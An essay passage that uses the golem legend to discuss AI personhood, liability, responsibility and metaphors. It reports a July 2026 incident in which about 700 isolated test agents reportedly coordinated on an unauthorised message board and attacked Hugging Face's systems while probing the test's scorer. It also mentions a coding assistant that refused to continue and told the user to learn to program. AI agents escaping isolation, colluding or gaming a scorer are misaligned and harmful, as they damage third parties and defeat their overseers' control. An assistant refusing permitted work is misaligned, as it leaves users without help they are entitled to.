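Emden then raised an objection to his own view. Rava sent the man to Zeira, so the man must have heard the instruction, and Jewish law treats a person who can hear but not speak as fully competent. Emden answered that if the man had been able to hear, he would also have been able to speak, so he must have followed gestures, like a dog trained to fetch and carry. This answer is weak, because the law Emden had just cited exists for people who can hear but not speak. Emden concluded that a golem is an animal in human form, like the calf that two rabbis create and eat in the same passage of the Talmud, and that killing it is no sin.

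Emden's comparison shows that counting towards the quorum of ten and being protected from killing are separate matters. A five-year-old doesn't count towards the quorum, but killing one is murder. Similarly, a court could refuse to let an AI system own property or sign contracts without deciding whether deleting it is wrong.

### Tests for a machine

A columnist in Jewish Vues is frustrated that so much Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the golem's legal status. The columnist concedes that the comparison may seem strained, since a golem is a body made by mystical means and AI is code. The old rulings are still useful, though, because they use different tests of whether a golem counts as a person. The man Rava created fails all of them, so the rabbis had little need to choose between them. The choice matters for a language model because it could pass some tests and fail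 others.

Ashkenazi's test is whether a being was born, which excludes every machine, however intelligent. Gershon Hanokh Leiner, a nineteenth-century Polish rabbi, pointed to Adam, who had no mother, as a counterexample. Ambrus reports that Leiner thought a golem could be fully human if its maker had no flaws. *Religion and the Robot*, an essay in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*, concludes that if a "man" must be born of a woman, robots, androids and dolphins are unlikely to qualify.

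Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, argues that a being is a person if it has a human soul, which he equates with human-level consciousness. He draws partly on a discussion of human clones by John Loike and Moshe Tendler, who proposed that a being is human if it was formed in or born from a human, shows moral intelligence, or can have children with a human. Navon treats all three criteria as signs of a soul. Moral intelligence is the only one that doesn't require a human body, so a machine that truly had it would be a person without being human.

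Navon considers Ashkenazi's test of birth an anomaly. He cites the scholar J. David Bleich's suggestion that rabbis who insisted on a human mother were thinking only of creatures without reason. Ashkenazi might have agreed if asked about a talking machine, but the wording of his responsum does not limit the test to such creatures.

| Writer | Test | Rava's man | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
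| Ashkenazi | It formed inside a human mother | Fails | Fails |
| Emden | It has understanding, which he links to hearing and speech | Fails | Disputed |
| Leiner | It has full human intelligence, whatever its origin | Fails, because Rava had flaws | Disputed |
| Navon | It has human-level consciousness | Fails | Fails at present, in his view |

Daniel Nevins wrote his responsum for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, which approved it by 18 votes to none in 2019. He concludes from the golem discussions that resembling a human being doesn't bring equal status. Machines may compute and even generate speech, he writes, but "they cannot feel responsible, fear failure, or love". He considers defining a person as someone who deals with others responsibly and reciprocally, and admits that some people can't do this, temporarily or permanently. He still counts them as persons because they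 belong to the class of people who can. A newborn baby belongs to that class mainly because its parents are human, so this definition still relies on the test of birth.

It is harder to decide how to treat a machine when nobody can tell whether it is conscious. Navon applies a rule of Jewish law that a person in doubt about a biblical commandment must take the stricter course. He concludes that if there is reasonable doubt about whether a machine has human-level consciousness, we should treat it as a full person.

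The rule works well for food, since someone who isn't sure whether a piece of meat is permitted can eat something else. It is less helpful with a machine that might be conscious and might be about to kill someone. Destroying the machine could be murder and leaving it alone could let someone die, so there is no stricter course. The conflict is often milder in practice, because a company can stop an AI system and keep its files.

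Copies raise a harder problem, which Emden never had to decide because his family's golem had one body. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, Navon's rule could protect the stored parameters, each running copy or each conversation. The company would have one possible person to look after if the rule protects the parameters, and a thousand if it protects each running copy.

### Oxen, slaves and chatbots

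If a golem is an animal in human form, Jewish law already has rules for the damage it does. Under the biblical law of the goring ox, as the Mishnah develops it, the owner pays half the damage for a first offence and all of it once the ox has a record of goring. Emden doesn't apply this law to the golem, but his view naturally implies that the maker must pay for the damage it does, and pay more if he has had a warning.

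Under the Mishnah, an owner is liable for damage done by his ox but not for damage done by his slave. In tractate Yadayim, the Sadducees, a rival Jewish sect, object that a man is more responsible for his slave than for his ox. The Pharisees reply that a slave has understanding, so one with a grudge could set fire to a neighbour's grain to make his master pay.

So a master owes less for the acts of a servant that understands more. This gives a company a selfish reason to have its AI system treated as a person, because the blame would then fall on something with no money. Air Canada tried something close to this in 2024. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The British Columbia tribunal that heard the case said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for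 its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

### Corporations as golems

Byron Sherwin, a rabbi and scholar, thought that American law already treated one kind of golem, the corporation, as a person. In *Golems Among Us* (2004), he called corporations golems because people create and dissolve them with words. As the political scientist Charles Rubin explains in The New Atlantis, Sherwin objected that courts had given corporations the rights of natural persons without an equivalent way to punish them. Sherwin wanted to take away their personhood altogether. He argued that Jewish law would treat a corporation as a partnership, with the stockholders as its creditors, so that owners and managers could answer directly for what it did.

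His main example was I. G. Farben, the German chemical company that took part in the Holocaust. It is a poor example for his remedy, because the company's legal personality did not stop an American court at Nuremberg from convicting thirteen of its executives in 1948. Corporate personhood also helps victims, who can sue the company for far more money than its managers own.

Sherwin's broader lesson is that people should make golems only if they are wise enough to know when to stop creating and rest, as God did. Sherwin lists signs that it is "time to stop creating", such as our artefacts running amok or the creatures we invented to serve us becoming our masters. Rubin suggests that wisdom should include stopping well before that.

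Rubin's main criticism is that Sherwin often seems to bring his conclusions to the sources instead of finding them there. For example, Sherwin defends technology with a Talmudic phrase about people as God's partners in creation. In context, the phrase describes a judge who gives a completely true judgment. Even if he sits for only an hour, it is "as if" he had become God's partner. The passage praises discernment and has no obvious connection with making things.

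Rubin makes a similar point about the golem. Sherwin draws practical lessons from it, but in most of the tradition the golem has no practical use and poses no danger. Its makers are exceptionally pious, and even they produce something defective. Sherwin replaces their lifelong discipline with attitudes such as gratitude and humility, which are much easier to adopt. He doesn't propose that engineers begin with years of religious study, so the people who build his modern golems will only by chance have the wisdom he requires.

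Rubin is right about the sources, so Sherwin's case against corporate personhood must rest on other arguments. The tradition offers better support for knowing when to stop. In a passage that Nevins cites, the Talmud explains one of God's names as "I am the One who said to the world, enough!", because the new world kept growing until God restrained it. Idel connects this with Elijah's growing golem, and Nevins suggests that restraint may also be the greatest challenge with AI. This supports Sherwin's rule but doesn't establish how large is too large.

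### Wiener's gadget worshiper

The makers Sherwin describes need wisdom, but some people want a machine so that they don't have to exercise judgement. Wiener called them gadget worshipers. They admire machines for their speed and accuracy, and Wiener thought they also want to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device that they can't fully understand but that seems objective. He considered this second motive harder to prove but very important.

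Wiener thought people had found ways to avoid responsibility long before computers. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. Adolf Eichmann, on trial for his part in the Holocaust, pointed to his superiors. A firing squad is given some blank cartridges among the live ones. If one rifle in five holds a blank, each soldier can tell himself there is a 20 per cent chance that he fired it, even though four bullets still hit the prisoner.

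The gadget worshiper chooses meek subordinates, and a machine is the meekest of all because it never objects. Even if his plans are close to immoral, it won't give him so much as "a questioning glance". The mute golem of Prague would suit him, but Jeremiah's golem, which tells its makers to destroy it, would not.

Current chatbots sometimes refuse a request, so they are less convenient than Wiener expected, but people are still tempted to use them to avoid responsibility. An insurer might use software to recommend whether to pay each claim, and require an employee to approve 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day, which gives her about two minutes for each. The company can say that a person made every decision, and she can say that she followed the system.

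The operator may well get the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the passengers. The nearest person absorbs the blame, and the rest of the system escapes it. Wiener's official uses the machine to avoid responsibility, whereas Elish's operator gets more of it than she deserves. In both cases, the people who designed the arrangement are hard to hold responsible.

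According to Gábor Ambrus, Facebook described itself as "merely a platform, on which others act" when critics held it responsible for Russian interference in the 2016 American election. Ambrus rejects this defence, but he also thinks it is too easy to cast the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as a reckless Frankenstein. He proposes a more generous comparison with Rabbi Loew, whose powerful servant becomes dangerous even though the rabbi means well.

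Ambrus attributes the danger to a tension between the "human" and the "subhuman" in both the golem and Facebook, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against this. His article also gives a plainer explanation. Facebook's software aimed to hold people's attention, and posts that provoked fear or anger spread fastest. This is an example of specification gaming, and people chose the software's aim. Ambrus concludes that Facebook's power does not excuse its leaders from responsibility.

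The comparison with Rabbi Loew works less well for Facebook's other great scandal, because it involved so many people, whereas Rabbi Loew never lets strangers use his golem. Facebook let a researcher collect data through an app, supposedly for academic purposes. Without authorisation, he passed on data from 50 million profiles to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which used it for Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

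### Golems from a factory

The Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", remarked in the 1930s that the robot is the golem made by mass production. Accounts differ on whether he had the golem in mind when he wrote the play. He told a London newspaper in 1924 that the idea came to him on an overcrowded tram, where the passengers seemed like machines. He later said he recognised the golem in the play only after he had finished it. Ambrus notes that the play never uses the word "golem", but considers its engagement with the legend undeniable.

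The play illustrates better than the legend how hard it can be to assign responsibility within a company. When the robots revolt and surround the factory, its managers argue about who is to blame. One of the scientists has secretly altered a few hundred robots because the director's wife asked him to. The man in charge of the accounts blames demand, saying that everybody wanted robots and the company was only responding to orders. Rabbi Loew can stop whenever he likes because he has no customers or competitors, whereas a company that stops may lose its customers to a rival.

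The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest recent example of golems in large numbers. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

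Nobody had ordered the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. Grimm's golem, by contrast, isn't allowed to leave the house, and its owner would notice if it did.

Large numbers make rare behaviour likely. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something harmful during a test, independently of the others. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

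1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11

and over a hundred such tests it is practically certain. Communication makes this worse, because one agent that finds a way out can tell the rest. The golem of Prague has no other golems to talk to, and couldn't talk to them if it had.

Looking for the guilty agent among the 700 makes little sense, because none of them can pay compensation and deleting one leaves the model's files untouched. The people who could have prevented the attack include those who trained the model, designed the test, built the barriers between agents and watched the results. Each group could reasonably have expected another group's safeguard to hold. They are in much the same position as the firing squad, except that nobody ordered them to cause harm.

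Rabbi Zeira is the closest figure in the tradition to an outside tester. He examines Rava's golem, recognises what it is, and immediately destroys it without asking Rava. METR, by contrast, could investigate OpenAI's agents and publish its findings, but OpenAI decided what to do about the agents, including which training to pause.

### Who pays

Legal responsibility stays with people and companies. No major legal system treats an AI system as a person that can own money or pay damages. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, which for ordinary negligence includes showing that the defendant took too little care.

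For many injuries, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation without showing that anyone was careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

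The directive also covers products with several makers. If a household robot breaks its owner's leg because of a fault in AI software that another company supplied, the owner can claim full compensation from either company and leave them to divide the cost. But a developer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence covers some of the unrecognised dangers that worried Wiener, although member states may remove it.

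The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt with his air fare. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face either, even if it had been in force in July. Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary law and show, for instance, that OpenAI ran the test negligently. The reports by OpenAI and METR would be the obvious place to look first for evidence.

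## How the choice of story shapes the discussion

The story people use to describe a dangerous machine partly determines whom they blame for it. Alternatives to the golem include Frankenstein's creature, the broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the genie, the monkey's paw and the robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* Writers often use them interchangeably as warnings, but the creatures want different things and their makers make different mistakes.

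### The golem and its rivals

Victor Frankenstein, the young scientist in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, runs away from his creature the night he brings it to life. It learns to speak by secretly listening to a family, teaches itself to read and hopes to make friends, but people who see it scream or attack it. It murders Frankenstein's young brother, then promises to leave Europe for good if Frankenstein makes it a female companion. He starts making her but tears her apart, and in revenge the creature kills his best friend and his bride.

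Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, emphasize that Frankenstein's creature is not violent at first and becomes so because nobody accepts it. The novelist Isaac Asimov called the usual robot plot the "Frankenstein" pattern, but they would call it the "Golem" pattern. As they describe it, someone creates a robot and eventually has to destroy it. That fits the golem better than Frankenstein's creature, which outlives its maker. But Asimov complained in 1964 about the opposite plot, in which robots destroy their creator. Among the older golem legends, only the one from Chelm ends that way, and only in the version told by Arnold and his followers.

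Goethe's broom has no understanding or desires. When the apprentice can't remember how to stop it, he splits it with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water until the sorcerer comes home. Čapek's robots start as obedient workers but eventually kill every human except one builder. He later finds that two robots have fallen in love and sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

| Story | Does the creature understand people? | Does it have aims of its own? | Whose fault is the disaster? | How does it end? |
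|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golem of Prague, Sabbath version | It understands orders | No | The rabbi's, because he forgot the shem | The rabbi pulls out the shem |
| Frankenstein's creature | Yes, very well | Yes, companionship and then revenge | Frankenstein's, for abandoning it, and its own | Frankenstein dies and the creature goes away to kill itself |
| The sorcerer's apprentice | No | No | The apprentice's | The sorcerer stops the broom |
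| The jinni in the jar | Yes | Yes, it intends to kill the fisherman | The jinni's | The fisherman tricks it back into the jar |
| The monkey's paw | Well enough to grant wishes cruelly | Only its enchanter's, to punish people who defy fate | The couple's and the enchanter's | The last wish sends the dead son away |
| Čapek's robots | Yes | Not at first | The managers', a scientist's and the customers' | The robots inherit the world |

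These differences affect what people ask after an accident. A commentator who compared the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to the golem story would ask why nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents sooner. One who compared it to the monkey's paw would ask about the test and what its scorer rewarded, and one who compared it to *R.U.R.* would ask about the commercial pressure on the company. Frankenstein's story is less useful here because, as far as METR could tell, the agents acted out of curiosity about the scorer, not revenge for how they had been treated. Several of these questions are worth asking about the same incident, and someone who settles on one story too early may ask only one.

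### Did Goethe and Shelley know the legend?

Writers sometimes claim that the golem inspired rival stories. A Global Voices article on golems and superheroes (2025) lists Frankenstein's monster among the characters inspired by the golem. In *Golem & AI* (2026), Sovhyra, Vytkalov and colleagues write that Shelley was probably familiar with the golem. Neither article offers evidence. Gelbin considers it an open question whether Goethe and Shelley borrowed from the golem story or its tellers borrowed from them.

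Jewish authors made the suggestion about Goethe in the 1840s, and Gelbin takes it as a sign of how highly they thought of him. Goethe could have known the legend. Arnold's letter had been in print since 1674, and in 1714 the scholar Johann Jakob Schudt repeated the story in a book published in Frankfurt, where Goethe grew up. But Goethe had a much closer source in a story by the second-century Greek satirist Lucian, in which a man enchants a pestle to fetch water, can't make it stop, chops it in two and ends up with two water carriers. Arnold's version of the golem story has no flood, so the flood probably passed from Goethe's poem to the golem.

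The dates also allow a connection to Shelley, because Grimm had published his version ten years before her novel. Her 1831 account of the novel's origins mentions a ghost-story competition, conversations about electricity and the origin of life, and a waking nightmare, but not Grimm's story. Her creature compares itself to Adam after reading *Paradise Lost*. Adam is also the model for the golem, so the creature and the golem can resemble each other without either having inspired the other.

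### A monster that people can stop

Charles Rubin explains in The New Atlantis why the golem appeals to people who discuss technology. Even in the versions where it gets out of control, somebody eventually tames it. Readers conclude that science and technology are dangerous but very useful, and that people need not lose control of them. Rubin himself is less cheerful and considers the golem a reminder of human limits.

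The legend's ending is reassuring in large part because of the kind of story it is. Prague has to survive in the legend because the people telling it know the city is still there. Čapek set his play in the future, so he was free to kill off nearly everyone. The fact that rabbis usually stop their golems is therefore very weak evidence about whether engineers will be able to stop their machines.

How reassuring the story is also depends on the version. In the Prague version, the rabbi pulls out the shem and has some damage to repair, but in Arnold's story the golem falls on its maker. Both golems end up as harmless clay, so a listener who remembers only that will miss the difference.

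### The golem as a hostile image of Jews

The convert Samuel Brenz reportedly attributed the golem to Jewish sorcery, and Zalman Zvi Aufhausen answered him in 1615. Gelbin traces a long hostile tradition from such accusations. Schudt, writing a century after Brenz, also treated Elijah's golem as a sign of sorcery and of what he called "Kabbalist lies".

German Romantic writers adopted Schudt's view of Jews in the early nineteenth century, as machines were beginning to change how people worked. Gelbin argues that these writers used the golem to project their own anxiety about what mass production was doing to human beings onto Jews. In Achim von Arnim's novella *Isabella of Egypt* (1812), a Polish rabbi makes a golem double of the woman the future emperor Charles V loves. In Gelbin's reading, the golem is deceitful and oversexed, and Arnim presents her as the image of her greedy Jewish maker.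 Arnim's dining club in Berlin excluded Jews, Jewish converts to Christianity, and the converts' children.

The composer Richard Wagner claimed in 1850 that Jews could only imitate German culture and never create it, and he blamed their supposedly deformed organs of speech. Gelbin sees the Romantics' mute, monstrous golem as a forerunner of this idea. The similarity should make writers on AI careful, even if Wagner wasn't thinking of golems. Many people now say that language models can only imitate. This is a fair criticism of a program, but illustrating it with a golem links it to the older claim about Jews.

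Gustav Meyrink's novel *The Golem* (1915) gives the creature a yellow complexion and "mongoloid features", and Gelbin thinks the book and its illustrations conveyed a stereotype of the eastern European Jew. Wegener's 1920 film is more ambivalent. Vudka points out that its rabbi seems to summon a demon and that the people of the ghetto swarm out of dark alleys like rats. But he adds that it shows their persecution, and Gelbin notes that the film makes the Christians who mock them look bad.

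Jewish writers repeatedly reclaimed the golem. The young reformers who wrote down the Prague tales from the 1830s onward attributed it to a famous scholar in an imperial capital and linked both to the German Enlightenment. Later, Peretz and Rosenberg turned it into a protector, and Scholem named a computer after it. But the borrowing went both ways. Rosenberg's stories, a Jewish defence against the blood libel, reached Wegener through Bloch's book and supplied much of the plot for his film with the demon and the dark alleys.

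The American novelist Marge Piercy made the protector an artificial intelligence in *He, She and It* (1991). Yod, a cyborg, defends a small free town of Jews against hostile corporations, and also becomes a lover and a stepfather. At the end, he dies in an attack on the town's enemies, having arranged for his maker's laboratory to blow up because he has concluded that nobody should make a conscious weapon. Most golem stories give readers reason to worry only about the town, but Piercy's novel makes them worry about Yod too.

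Gelbin doubts that anyone can remove the golem's demonic associations, because they are too deeply embedded in popular culture. Her example is *Golem*, a 2014 show by the British theatre company 1927 about people's dependence on devices such as smartphones. The show never mentions Jews, but its title appears in vaguely Hebrew-looking letters on a yellow background. The plot of a servant that gets out of hand is harmless enough in a talk about AI, but the accompanying pictures are more likely to cause trouble, especially if they show a sinister rabbi at a keyboard.

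### The golem without the ghetto

In *The Golem Lives On*, an introduction to an exhibition at the Jewish Museum Berlin, Lüdicke (2016) uses the golem as a metaphor for "phenomena, technologies, or inventions that get out of hand". She applies it to robotics, genetic research, artificial intelligence and political movements. Most people use the word this way when they discuss technology, but this use leaves out why anyone would make a golem.

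Barthelmess and Furbach mention the attacks on the ghetto, but they explain the golem's failure as a punishment for trying to be like God, which they say all the Abrahamic religions forbid. The oldest golem story doesn't fit this explanation. In the Talmud, nobody punishes Rava for making a man, or the two rabbis who create a calf and eat it. Barthelmess and Furbach contrast the supposed Western fear of robots with Japan, where Astro Boy, a robot boy in comics, is a national hero. But they also report that a comparison of Japanese and American university staff found no difference in attitudes. They conclude that robots, except military ones, are no real menace and that the fear of them comes from culture and religion. Even if the fear does come from religion, it could still be justified, and people would have to examine the machines to find out whether it is.

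In Rosenberg's book, the Jews of Prague will go on facing false charges of murder if the Maharal does not make the golem. A reader may still think that he takes too great a risk, but has to weigh it against that danger. When the story is retold as a general warning about machines, without the ghetto, the danger of doing nothing is gone, and it seems obvious that he should not have made the golem.

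The golem's purpose also limits what its maker may do. Rosenberg's Maharal uses the golem to protect people who have no other defence, and destroys it once he thinks the danger has passed. A hospital that uses an AI agent to find weaknesses in its own computers before criminals do can fairly compare itself with him. A company that builds a more dangerous agent because a competitor might build one first may describe itself as equally threatened, but the comparison would not be fair. Readers of the protective version can therefore ask who is in danger, who will control the golem, and when its maker will destroy it.

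This loss is smaller than it may seem, because the protector is a recent part of the legend. Arnold's story never included the defence of the ghetto, so someone who uses it as a warning about machines that grow hasn't left that defence out.

The golem's role as protector survived much better in American comics. Global Voices quotes Stan Lee, who created the Hulk with Jack Kirby, as saying that "the Incredible Hulk is a Golem". It also makes a case for Superman as a golem, since two sons of Jewish immigrants invented him in the 1930s to defend the powerless. Lee's remark begins "When you think about it", which sounds more like a comparison made afterwards than a memory of how he invented the Hulk. But the comparison shows that the golem doesn't have to symbolize lost control.

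### Beyond master and servant

Most films about artificial beings centre on whether people will stay in control or the machines will take over. Vudka thinks the golem offers other possibilities. He starts from Wegener's golem, which does chores on command from the moment it comes to life, grows visibly more agitated and finally revolts. Vudka finds the same relationship between master and servant in Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they would cause harm, and may protect itself only if doing so breaks neither of the other laws. The laws protect people but also keep the robot a servant, and Vudka notes that hardly anyone considers them from the robot's side.

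Vudka bases his alternative on old comparisons. The golem is made in the image of man, as Adam was made in the image of God, and Adam also disobeyed his maker. In one tradition of Jewish mysticism, even the creation of the world begins with a breakdown, when the vessels that hold the divine light shatter and their fragments become the material of the world. He therefore treats the golem's disobedience as part of a cycle in which each breakdown produces a new form of life.

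Vudka then looks for films in which the machine is neither a slave nor a tyrant. In an episode of the South Korean film *Doomsday Book* (2012), a robot in a Buddhist monastery becomes enlightened. The manufacturer wants to terminate it, the monks defend it, and it gives up its life for the sake of peace. In *Her* (2013), an operating system outgrows the man who loves it and leaves. The *Matrix* trilogy ends with a truce between people and machines after its hero joins himself to the machines. Vudka suggests that machines might enlighten us, leave us alone or merge with us, and that "we do not have to fear AI".

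The films can't support that conclusion, because a scriptwriter decides whether the robot turns out good or murderous. They do show that people can imagine relationships with machines other than control. This matters most if machines turn out to have interests, since keeping a conscious being as a permanent servant would need a much better justification than convenience. If a machine has no interests, obedience does it no harm, and "slave" is the wrong word for it.

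For now, people need to be able to correct AI systems, because an enlightened machine and a persuasive fraud could make the same speech about peace. The monks in *Doomsday Book* have lived with their robot and believe in it, but the audience knows it is enlightened only because that is the film's premise.

### Golems and the uncanny valley

Sovhyra and colleagues, in the journal *Culture Unbound*, treat the golem as a monster that changes with the fears of each period. It can be a slave, a protector, a rebel or a murderer, and they think this flexibility explains its popularity. They connect the golem with the uncanny valley, an idea that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. People warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, suddenly find it repellent when it is almost but not quite convincing, and warm to it again only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Movement makes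 the effect stronger.

This may explain some reactions to humanoid robots, but it doesn't apply easily to the golem or to a language model. Rosenberg's golem passes for an ordinary man, so nobody outside the ghetto finds it repellent. A chatbot has no face or body to look slightly wrong. Judges in the Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual person, so its likeness to a human clearly didn't put them off. People who picture AI as a creepy android may therefore be watching for the wrong thing, because a pleasant voice or a friendly message won't alarm them in the same way.

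The article also shows how a monster story can distort the facts. Sovhyra and colleagues give the golem of Prague the ending from Chelm, in which the golem kills its maker, and draw a lesson from his death. They repeat a claim that a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory mistook a worker for a threat to its task and calculated that the best solution was to push him into another machine. The worker, Kenji Urada, died in 1981 while repairing a robot that he had not completely switched off. An industrial robot of that period repeated a fixed series of movements and couldn't identify a threat or calculate how to remove one, so the protection Urada needed was a barrier and a reliable off switch.

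Some of Sovhyra and colleagues' newer examples are more ordinary failures. A Slovenian film director asked ChatGPT for a script, and it agreed to deliver one in two weeks, then kept making excuses. A programming assistant called Cursor stopped after about 750 to 800 lines of code and told the user to learn to program instead. Sovhyra and colleagues call such behaviour disobedience, though they put the word in quotation marks. They report that Cursor probably responded this way because its model had trained on forums where experts tell beginners to do their own work. If so, the assistant was imitating people, and a developer could correct the behaviour with different training.

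The article's legal argument has similar problems. It recommends that specialists not play down AI's contribution to creative work, partly because courts in South Africa and Australia supposedly recognised a program called DABUS as an inventor. South Africa's patent office did grant a patent naming DABUS, but no court there had ruled on the matter. One Australian judge accepted the program as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court unanimously overturned his decision the following year.

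### Do metaphors change what people think?

Most Americans don't seem to think of golems when they think of AI. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 12,933 people in the United States in twelve separate months between May 2023 and August 2024, asking for the best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers used software to group the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, then merged the groups into twenty.

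| Metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% |
| Child | 4% |
| God | 1% |
| Character from folklore | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

The folklore group has 78 answers, including fairy godmothers, ghosts and the devil. One person chose the golem and called it "extremely accurate". They wrote that a golem has no will of its own and acts only on its creator's desires, but also that it will inevitably turn on its creator and destroy him. It is hard to see how a servant with no will of its own could rebel. Contradictions like this tend to appear when people combine several versions of the legend.

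The genie was about six times as common as all the folklore characters combined. Writers on AI safety use it to warn about careless wishes, and one respondent similarly said that the genie in *Aladdin* does what it is told whatever the consequences. But Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a genie were mostly thinking of its marvellous powers, so a speaker who makes the comparison as a warning may instead leave the audience impressed by AI.

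Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI seem. A language model estimated how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it", and the score is

log(P(he or she) / P(it))

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.6 and "it" has 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A metaphor that scores above zero counts as humanlike. Over the survey period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 per cent and their average warmth by 41 per cent, while their average competence fell by 8 per cent. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine.

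People's metaphors were also related to how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and experience with AI tools explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the twenty metaphors raised this to about 15 per cent, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and humanlikeness raised it to 21 per cent. Willingness to use AI followed a similar pattern. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

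This doesn't show that a metaphor changes anyone's trust, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who compares AI to a wise old friend probably already trusted it. To find out whether the metaphor itself affects trust, researchers need to assign metaphors to people at random.

Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested how metaphors affect people's views on crime in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Participants read a short report about rising crime in an invented city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both. Participants who read about a beast were more likely to recommend police and prisons, by nearly 20 percentage points in the first experiment, while those who read about a virus were more likely to recommend social reform. Hardly anyone named the metaphor as a reason for their answer.

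Gerard Steen and colleagues did not find the effect in four follow-up experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the report without either metaphor, and in two experiments they asked for people's views before and after reading. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion had shifted since their first experiments, so the policy options no longer measured quite the same thing. They found the effect again after updating the options. An influence that depends so much on how researchers measure it is probably modest, and may be weaker still on subjects where people already have firm opinions.

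The same method would work for the golem. Researchers could give people reports of an accident with an AI agent that differ only in whether the headline mentions a golem, Frankenstein or a faulty tool, and ask what the government should do. They would also need a version whose headline mentions none of the three, to tell whether the golem headline had alarmed readers or the tool headline had calmed them.

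Metaphors may matter more in law and policy, where officials have to fit a new technology into an existing category. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023) reviews their use and collects 55 analogies for AI. Maas argues that they can influence a technology at five stages: when inventors develop it, when academics study it, when politicians set the agenda, when officials make policy and when courts decide cases. A legislator who thinks of AI as a tool will look to the rules for products, while one who thinks of it as a weapon may look to arms control.

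Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about an analogy in June 2025. Authors had sued Anthropic and Meta for training language models on their books without permission. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup compared the authors' worry about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. Two days later, in the Meta case, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child who learns to write can't flood the market with millions of competing works. Both judges ruled for the companies on the training itself, but Chhabria did so mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. He expected authors with better evidence to win in many cases.
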